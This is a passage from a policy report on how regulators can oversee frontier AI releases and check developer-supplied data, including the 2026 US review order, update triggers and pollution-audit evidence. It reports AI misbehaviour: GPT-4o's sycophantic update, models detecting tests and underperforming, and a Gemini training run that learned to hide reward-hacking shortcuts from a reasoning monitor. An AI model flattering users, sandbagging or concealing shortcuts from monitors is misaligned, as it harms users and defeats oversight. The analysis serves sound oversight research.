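Compliance software for AI tends to concentrate on the first group. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) present *Traccia*, a system that turns telemetry into evidence for five provisions of the EU AI Act. Three of the provisions concern logs, and the other two cover human oversight and telling users about AI. Most of the researchers work for Algen.AI, the company behind the product. Traccia gives each record a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so that anyone who holds the original code can detect a later alteration. A hash can't show that the record was true or complete to begin with. Article 15, which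 requires accuracy and robustness, is not among the five provisions. Traccia does assess the meaning of a model's outputs, but that assessment can be wrong in ways that reading a log setting can't.

A company can sometimes replace a requirement about how a model behaves with one about how the system is configured. For example, it would be hard to prove that an office assistant will never email personnel files to a stranger. The company could instead block the assistant from emailing anyone outside the agency, and software could confirm every hour that the block is still in place. In Srivastava's formula for expected loss, the block reduces the chance that a failure causes harm, however often the model fails. This method doesn't work when the answer itself could cause harm. A medical chatbot has to give advice to be useful, so its developer still has to test that advice after each update.

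## Frontier AI models: frequent releases under government review

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new frontier models every few months, and no US law requires federal approval before release. But in June 2026, the president ordered a voluntary review lasting up to 30 days, and the government used export controls to take one company's best models off the market for almost three weeks.

### A 30-day review and the release calendar

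The table shows when developers would have had to hand over some of the main 2026 models for a full 30-day review ending on the release date. Four of the release dates come from *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), and the rest come from company announcements and press coverage.

| Model | Developer | Public release | Start of a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | 10 May |
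| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 9 July | 9 June |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 13 August | 14 July |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | 2 August |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 2 September | 3 August |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 10 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Mid-November | Mid-October |

At least one review would have been under way on about three-quarters of the days between 10 May and mid-November, and three would have overlapped in early August. The share is still about two-thirds without Google's Flash models, which are cheaper versions that a review of the most capable models might leave out. The true share would be higher, because a full list would include other models, such as Gemini 4.

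A review does not have to reduce the number of releases, because a developer can train its next model while the government tests the current one. It delays each release by up to 30 days, or less if the developer runs its own final tests at the same time. But reviewers would have little time to learn from one version before the next arrived. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after 3.7, so a full 30-day review of 3.8 would have started before 3.7 was released.

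The reviewed model may also differ from the released one. If reviewers find a fault, the developer must change the model or the software around it, and someone must then decide which tests to repeat. A developer could submit a different version from the one it sells, as some have done with public benchmarks.

### From a voluntary review to export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and the White House began planning a review of such models. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set the limit at 30 days.

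The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to create a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", so the public launch can come even later. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release.

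The benchmark would be the easiest part of this process to automate. The government could run it on every new version without relying on the developer's results, and because the questions are secret, developers could not tune their models to them. But the order limits the benchmark to hacking, so a model that scored as harmless could still give unsafe medical advice. The order also leaves the decision to an official, who must consult several others.

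On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A US official said that Anthropic had refused to fix vulnerabilities in them. Anthropic replied that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, carried similar risks, Digital Today reported.

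The government had acted on threat reports from private companies, but CyberScoop found that older commercial, open-source and Chinese models already had the abilities those reports described. If so, a fixed threshold applied to every model would have either flagged those models too or cleared Fable. This consistency is one of the better arguments for automating part of a review.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Facchini, Anthropic had added a new safety filter but left the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) unchanged. A program that compared the model file's digital fingerprints before and after would have found no update, although the filter changed what users could get from the product.

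### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

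The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, then did more testing. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, after a limited launch of 13 days.

The White House finished the framework for future reviews in early August but kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit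 models as close to release as possible, which makes the tests more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to fix any problems.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unpublished in mid-October. A company that wasn't at the August briefings cannot easily build software to check its models against the framework's criteria.

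There may also be fewer outside checks on the government's conclusions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models before release under voluntary agreements. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported in September that the two companies would not let the institute test their new models.

### Is the review a licence?

A White House official denied that the government had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

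The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. OpenAI agreed to a limited launch two weeks after the government forced a rival's models off the market, so it had good reason to think that refusing would harm it. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, also worries that a president could secretly favour some companies over others. Lawyers at Skadden call the order itself comparatively light-touch, but warn that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

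The official is right that the order creates no licence. The export controls did create one, since the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required". For 18 days, Anthropic needed permission to give foreigners access to its models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the company had first rejected requests to fix the models or withdraw them. If his account is accurate, it supports the critics' view that a company can't refuse an informal request without risking a formal order. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much that risk influenced its decision.

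In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) suggests how to make the review predictable. The government would publish the capabilities that trigger a review but could keep its test methods secret, as it does when it sets export limits for encryption. Each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a fixed-length delay, or a restriction under a named law. If the government did not decide in time, the developer could release the model.

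That last rule would be a simple form of automated approval. It would protect developers from indefinite delay, but an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. The release calendar makes this a real possibility, since several models could arrive in the same month. A better rule might allow one short extension if the benchmark score is above a preset level.

The events since June are too few to show whether government review makes frontier models safer. They show that the government can test a model and settle on a release date within weeks when the developer's experts are available to help, but not whether the delay prevented any attacks or how many useful repairs it held up. De Mooy notes that soon after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so outsiders can't count the reviews or compare their results.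 Even if the government had reviewed all five Fable and GPT releases in the table and none had led to a serious attack, the true share of reviewed releases that lead to one could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

### Which updates need a new review?

Executive Order 14409 does not mention updates to a model that the government has already reviewed. It refers to "new AI models" and models "under development", and either phrase could include a point release such as Fable 5.1. The reported August definition is based on capabilities, which suggests that a more capable point release would need a review whatever its version number. The government tested GPT-5.6, also a point release, for weeks.

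It is harder to tell whether the framework covers smaller changes. De Mooy points out that further training after the main training run can make a model more dangerous at little cost. A review triggered only by computing power would miss this. She wants reviewers to look for such changes, but nobody outside the briefings knows whether this is part of the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies were asking similar questions before the August meeting because they wanted to know early whether models in development would be covered.

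State laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models address updates more explicitly. They require developers to publish or file documents, but none requires a regulator's approval before a release.

| Rules | What triggers new paperwork | Who applies the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one | The developer, using criteria in its own safety framework |
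| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, since lawmakers amended the act to follow California's closely | The developer |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | For large developers, an independent audit every year from 2028 | The calendar |
| EU code of practice, for models with systemic risk | A change that materially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable; for its most capable models, usually also every six months | The developer, which sends its report to the EU's AI Office |

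California's law does not define "substantially modified", just as the EU AI Act leaves parts of "substantial modification" undefined. Two companies could therefore make the same change, with only one publishing a report. A company can also revise its criteria for what counts as substantial, although it must publish and justify material revisions to its framework within 30 days.

The EU code comes closer to tracking the changes that matter. It gives examples of changes that could require a new report, such as further training or access to new tools, even if the model keeps its name. When a developer deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model, but this depends on the developer recognising that the change matters.

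The annual audit in Illinois is hard to avoid but infrequent. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, so an auditor who tested only the current model once a year would miss most versions. An auditor who examined the records of every update could still find out whether the company had followed its own rules.

Software could make these triggers more consistent. A developer could run a fixed set of tests after every change to the model, its filters or its tools, and file a new report whenever a score moved by more than a preset amount. The developer would no longer have to guess in advance which changes were substantial. The tests would still need to cover whatever the change had affected, which the tests for one GPT-4o update failed to do.

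### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and restored an earlier version in about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The company had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes probably weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

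Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and real users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the test scores and the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

An automated gate would probably have approved the update too, unless someone had given it a different kind of rule.

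| Rule in the gate | Evidence before release | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Offline scores must stay above fixed limits | Scores looked good | Approve |
| Users must not like the new version much less than the old one | Users seemed to prefer it | Approve |
| Flattery must not increase beyond a set margin | OpenAI had no such launch test | Reject, if the test was good enough |
| Any serious doubt from an expert tester goes to a human | Some testers had doubts | Refer to a human |

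A larger user trial would not have helped. It would have measured more precisely how much users liked the new version, but the problem was that they liked answers that were bad for them. Continuous certification based on the same ratings would have had the same weakness, because the thumbs-up data that helped cause the flattery would also have made the certificate seem justified.

Referring the update to a human might not have stopped it either, because people at OpenAI already knew about the testers' doubts and released it anyway. A gate could have required them to record why they were overruling the testers, or to run a longer trial before a full release. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the measurements look good.

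The case also shows that a model's name is a poor guide to whether the model has changed. By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, all under the same name. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If California's law had been in force, OpenAI might well have decided for the same reason that the update was not a substantial modification.

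### How a fairness audit goes out of date

Facchini measured how such changes affect people who rely on old tests. New York City, for example, requires employers to get an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and each audit is valid for a year. Facchini asked whether an audit of a language model would still describe the model a year later.

The study gave each model a start-up pitch with a short profile of the founder and asked whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, origin and university varied. Names signalled gender and origin, and the universities were either elite, such as Harvard, or less prestigious, such as the University of Utah. Each model was given each of the 216 profiles 25 times, for a total of 5,400 decisions per audit.

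Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, Facchini repeated the audit on the latest models and added five more pitches, for a total of 248,400 decisions. By September 2026, only one of the original four models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and on the same service. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the company hosting DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service used for the audit.

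Founders from elite universities got more money on average in all 16 audits that used the original pitch. The table shows how the size of this advantage changed. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of the model's amounts.

| Comparison | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 in 2025 and 2026 | €16,950 (d = 0.47) | €12,966 (d = 0.37) |
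| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, same day in 2026 | €12,966 (d = 0.37) | €24,987 (d = 0.34) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) and 3.7 Flash (2026) | €32,141 (d = 0.42) | €21,051 (d = 0.41) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) and V4 (2026) | €31,421 (d = 0.24) | €75,055 (d = 0.77) |
| Mistral Large, 2024 version (audited 2025) and 2025 version (audited 2026) | €24,084 (d = 0.23) | €19,691 (d = 0.51) |

The old audits therefore indicated the direction of the bias well but its size poorly. A regulator who knew only the 2025 result for DeepSeek would have correctly expected its successor to favour elite founders, but would have expected less than half the actual gap in euros. Of the changes in elite advantage between old models and their successors, only DeepSeek's remained statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons.

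The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed while keeping the same name is weaker. A joint test of nine effects, including those of gender and origin, found a difference between the two years (p = 0.005). But no single effect was significant after correction when Facchini allowed for there being only 36 founder names, and joint tests on so few groups can give false positives more often than the p-value suggests. A repeat five weeks later supports a real change, as it gave almost the same elite advantage as in September 2026 (d = 0.38).

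Claude Fable 5.1 changed more quickly, with its elite advantage rising from d = 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the version label returned with each answer stayed the same. Facchini repeated each audit only once, so the rise could be normal variation between runs rather than a real change in the model. A gate triggered only by a new version label would have missed the shift in either case.

Developers' notices are not a dependable trigger either. OpenAI and Mistral say they give six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, but each gave three months for a model in the study. Google states no minimum for its stable models. On 8 October 2026 it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash and announced this in its changelog. A company that had audited 3.7 would have been using a model it had not tested from that day. No contract Facchini examined guaranteed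 that a particular model would stay the same.

Facchini recommends a new audit after each change by the provider, and a record in every response of which model produced it. A test like this one could also be repeated every night, since all 5,400 decisions in the second Claude audit took just over an hour. Anyone with paid access to a model could run it, so a regulator would not need to ask the developer for any data.

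Choosing what the nightly test should measure would be harder. When Mistral replaced its model, the elite advantage fell in euros but more than doubled as a standardized effect size (d), because the new model's amounts varied much less. The update would have passed a limit on the gap in euros but might have failed a limit on d. When DeepSeek replaced its model, the gap between the amounts given to elite and other funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap between the shares of each group that received any funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points.

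## How firms behave when regulators rely on their data

A regulator can run a test like Facchini's on any model it can pay to use. Developers hold most of the other evidence, including internal test results, crash records and logs of how people use a product. Little research measures how honestly AI developers report such data. The best evidence on honest reporting comes from pollution control, where researchers could measure the same air or water themselves and compare their results with the official figures.

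### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

In Gujarat, India, highly polluting factories must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state pollution board. Auditors who file false reports can lose their licences. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial of 473 factories, most of them textile plants.

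Half of the factories hired and paid their own auditors as usual. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- **Assignment:** they chose each factory's auditor at random.
- **Payment:** auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Factories in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.
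- **Rechecks:** independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

The engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories in the ordinary system. The table shows the results there for airborne particles.

| Particle readings in the ordinary system | Auditors' reports | Engineers' readings |
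|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Auditors had apparently invented many readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories covered by the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

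Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less than those in the ordinary group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely high readings in the ordinary group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

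The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped. The rechecks were probably a stronger threat than their 20% rate suggests. If each factory has a one in five chance of a recheck and an auditor invents readings at ten factories, there is an 89% chance that engineers will visit at least one.

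European notified bodies and FedRAMP's assessors are also paid by the companies they examine. The Gujarat results don't show that these assessors falsify anything, but a regulator could check in the same way, by having someone else repeat a random sample of their tests.

### Automatic air monitors in China

Chinese local governments used to collect and report their own air quality data while the central government pressed them to reduce pollution. The central government then automated the monitors on different dates in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, just before and just after each switch. The air was unlikely to get much worse on the same day the new system started.

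Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. It is estimated to have risen in more than 70% of the cities, according to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Featured Chart*, so the problem was not limited to a few dishonest ones. New instruments could read higher than old ones for technical reasons, but that would not easily explain why Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters then, so the earlier figures had probably led some of them to take too few precautions.

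This is the best evidence in favour of automating regulators' data collection. Automation worked because officials with a reason to report clean air no longer handled the readings. An AI developer's telemetry is also automatic, but it usually runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can still change or filter it before anyone else sees it.

People can also tamper with what an automated sensor measures. In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into the intakes of automatic monitors to lower the readings, and a court later convicted several people. A developer could similarly keep difficult cases out of the product while the monitoring software is running.

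### Cleaner air on monitoring days

Many American air monitors run only one day in six, which costs about half as much as running them every day. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the schedule a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air around these monitors on days when they were on and days when they were off.

Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap rose to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and it almost vanished when the county's air had recently been good. It also disappeared after a monitor closed, and there was no gap around monitors that ran every day. These patterns are hard to explain by weather or chance. Local governments seem to have played a part, since on monitored days they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute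 less.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a similar problem with fine particles. Pollution was about 9% higher on days when monitors that ran every third day were off. Among the sites with worse air on unmonitored days, 18% would have failed the legal standard instead of passing it if those days had counted. This may overstate the problem, because some sites will have had worse air on unmonitored days by chance. The EPA agreed to restrict access to the monitoring schedule and to screen sites using other measurements.

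A developer that knows when a regulator will test its chatbot could use slower, more careful settings that day. Unannounced tests would prevent this, and they cost little when software runs them.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, so the laboratory readings were accurate but did not reflect the cars' emissions in normal driving.

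Outsiders exposed the scheme. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on real roads with portable equipment. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another up to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested updated cars and found they still broke the limit. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

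In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to US criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It had already accepted a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly for buying back or repairing cars. Prosecutors said employees had also used an earlier software update to make the cars better at recognising tests, while telling regulators it was meant to fix faults. An automated check based on the standard laboratory test would have passed that update.

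AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, even if no engineer programmed them to. Developers have started to look for this, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would produce accurate but misleading results, as Volkswagen's cars did.

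### Cruise and late crash reports

An order that NHTSA first issued in June 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, some within a day or a few days of learning about them. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, broke this rule after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's initial written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

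Cruise had video of the whole event. A law firm it hired found that employees had tried to play the video in meetings with officials, but that internet problems had often interrupted it and the employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud. California's motor vehicle department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted to submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

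A check for missing fields, like FedRAMP's, could not have caught the omission. Software could have compared the written report with the car's movement data, but only if regulators had required Cruise to submit both.

Late reports are easier to detect than missing ones. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it. Violations of the crash-reporting order can bring fines of roughly $28,000 a day each, but the audit's opening does not establish that Tesla committed any. NHTSA could spot the delay by comparing two dates in each report, and a program could do the same for every company. This check would still miss crashes that a company never reports.

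### Publishing the best of many results

Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025.

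To measure how much luck could raise a score, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error of about 21 points for each score, but a company could have published the higher score and withdrawn the other. If a company tested 27 equally good versions with that margin of error, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average.

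Companies also have a legitimate reason to test several versions, since one may be better. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap may reflect a difference in quality. Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of private testing, but their figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The test with identical copies is more convincing. Eight of the 13 researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the result. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many versions a company can test privately at once.

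A regulator faces the same problem if it sees only the report of a passed test. It can't tell whether the developer tested one version of an update or 27, and statistical corrections for repeated testing work only if someone counts all the attempts.

Companies can also publish no results at all. In April 2025, Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had apparently promised governments it would publish. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, dated 9 May 2025, gave some safety information and said that a detailed technical report would follow once the model series was generally available. People were using the model before they could read the results, though the delay does not mean that the results were bad.

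### How a training error hid a model's shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write that it will change the test instead. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run that had accidentally penalized the written reasoning for mentioning such shortcuts. The model could then take a shortcut and avoid the penalty by not mentioning it.

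*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the error, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation.

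Suppose the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, and the model took 1,000 of them at the start of training. It would have mentioned 888 and left 112 unmentioned. By the end of training it would have taken 1,260, with about 801 mentioned and about 459 unmentioned. A monitor that caught every mention would have shown a 10% fall in shortcuts, although the model was taking 26% more of them and leaving four times as many unmentioned.

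The run was small and not part of any product, so the figures may not apply to other models. Google uses the run to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But a regulator could accidentally cause the same problem if approval depended on how rarely a model's reasoning mentioned cheating, because developers would then have a reason to train models not to mention it.

### Four faults in supplied data

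These cases involve four different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

| Fault | Examples | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **False data:** the figures are wrong | Auditors' readings in Gujarat; air quality reports in China | Independent repeats of a random sample |
| **Selected data:** the figures are right but come from unusual conditions or the best of many attempts | Air on monitoring days; Volkswagen's laboratory tests; private versions on Chatbot Arena | Unannounced tests in normal use; a record of every attempt |
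| **Missing data:** a result or an event never reaches the regulator | Cruise's reports; the delayed Gemini safety report | A second source; deadlines with consequences |
| **Spoiled measure:** training or management improves the figure without improving what it stands for | Google's training error; the thumbs-up ratings behind GPT-4o's flattery | A second measure that nobody uses as a target |

Secure hardware that signs each test result can prevent later changes to the figures. But Volkswagen's laboratory readings were genuine, so the hardware would have signed them.

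Deliberately withheld data can be hard to tell from a quiet period or a technical fault. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a way to detect strategic gaps in air monitoring. They use local governments' own pollution alerts to identify days when officials expected bad air, then examine whether the officials skipped monitoring on those days. An AI regulator could similarly check whether telemetry tends to fail just after a major update or during a surge in complaints. It would be safer to treat a long gap as a failed check until the developer explains it.

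A measure can lose its value without anyone lying. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from similar questions. Raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. A company that did this could report the higher score truthfully, so fines for false reporting would not deter it.

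### Can penalties and reputation keep developers honest?

Developers can fairly reply that regulators often have no other source. A carmaker may be the only one that knows how many miles its customers drive with a system switched on. Only the company behind a chatbot holds the millions of conversations people have had with it, and many users would object if the company sent theirs to the government. Developers can also point out that dishonesty is expensive. Volkswagen's US settlements and penalties came to as much as $19 billion, and Cruise lost its permits within weeks and its funding about a year later. Google also published unflattering details of its own training error.

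But a penalty works only if a company expects to be caught. Suppose cheating earns a company an amount G, and the company would pay a penalty F if caught, which happens with probability p. Someone who cares only about money will be honest only if

p × F > G

A fine of $100 million won't deter a company from cheating to earn $10 million if the chance of detection is below 10%. Volkswagen sold the cars for about six years before it admitted the deception, and the regulators had not commissioned the road tests that exposed it. In Gujarat, dishonest auditors could already lose their licences under the law, but they kept filing false reports when nobody checked.

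Reputation can also give auditors a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's factories chose their own auditors, so an auditor known for leniency could win business. A notified body that competes for AI developers' business might have the same incentive.

Penalizing companies for the number of problems they report also gives them a reason to collect less data. A carmaker that collects detailed data on every bump, for example, will report more crashes than one that learns only of crashes that set off the airbags. Regulators should instead punish concealment much more severely than an honest report of the same problem, and require all companies to meet a minimum standard of data collection.

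A regulator can check a developer's data even when the developer is the only source. The Gujarat engineers repeated only a fifth of the readings. A chatbot regulator could ask for a small random sample of conversations, with personal details removed, as long as the regulator or an independent body drew the sample.

### How far the factory evidence applies to AI developers

The pollution studies help predict what can go wrong, but not how often. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries, and only their study deals with private companies paying private auditors. The Chinese and American studies mainly concern local governments. The transport cases became famous because they were serious, so they can't be used to estimate how many companies mislead regulators. Still, similar behaviour has appeared among public officials and private companies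 in India, China and the United States, so AI developers are unlikely to be an exception.

AI developers are in some ways easier to check than factories. The engineers in Gujarat had to travel to each factory and collect samples, whereas a regulator can test a hosted model from its own office. The leading AI companies are also few and well known, and journalists, researchers and competitors examine their models closely.

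Other differences make AI assessments harder to check than pollution audits. The Gujarat engineers could measure the same chemicals with the same methods ten days later. An AI developer might have replaced the model by then, and assessors may disagree about what counts as safe advice. A developer could also recognise a regulator's account and give it better answers than ordinary customers get. Random assignment of assessors works less well for frontier models, because few organisations have the skills to test them and some of these organisations work closely with the developers.

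Medical AI would be a better place to repeat the Gujarat trial, since it has many manufacturers and often measurable criteria such as sensitivity. A regulator could randomly assign half the updates to independently paid assessors, leave the rest under the usual system, and then retest updates from both groups. If wrongful passes were as common as false readings in Gujarat and fell by as much, about 40 updates in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate of wrongful passes fell from 5% to 1%, the trial would need about 280 updates in each group for the same chance.

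## Technical checks on data supplied by developers

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its chatbot breaks a safety rule in 1% of conversations, when the true rate is 3%. The developer may have altered the figure, or it may have tested only short conversations when the chatbot mostly breaks the rule in long ones. Signed logs, secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular result and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the developer measured the right thing or that its sample resembled real use. The regulator needs to run its own tests to check those.

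### Signed, append-only logs

A developer can add entries to an append-only log but can't change or remove old ones without leaving a trace. Each entry contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous entry. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The developer could still hide the edit by recalculating all the later hashes, so it should also sign the latest hash and send it to the regulator, say once a day.

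*Right to History* (2026) describes Certificate Transparency, a system of such logs already in public use, which records the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The logs arrange hashes in a tree, so anyone can check one entry without downloading the rest. In a log of 80 million events, the proof for one entry takes up about 3 KB, so checking an entry takes negligible resources.

Missing entries are a bigger problem. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a tool that filters what AI assistants see on a shared screen. The tool's log check detects changed or reordered entries but accepts an empty log, or one that has lost its most recent entries. Daily signed hashes would expose the loss of any entry that the regulator already had a hash for, but not an event that the developer never recorded, such as the dragging of a pedestrian that Cruise left out of its crash reports.

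A log is therefore most useful when the developer must record every test of an update before running it, and so before knowing the result. A company that tries 27 versions will then have 27 entries, and the regulator can correct for the repeated attempts. Someone outside the company also has to monitor the log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents its own signed receipts for AI decisions as local evidence only, because a signature means little unless outsiders can check whose it is and monitor what the signer publishes.

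### Attestation by secure hardware

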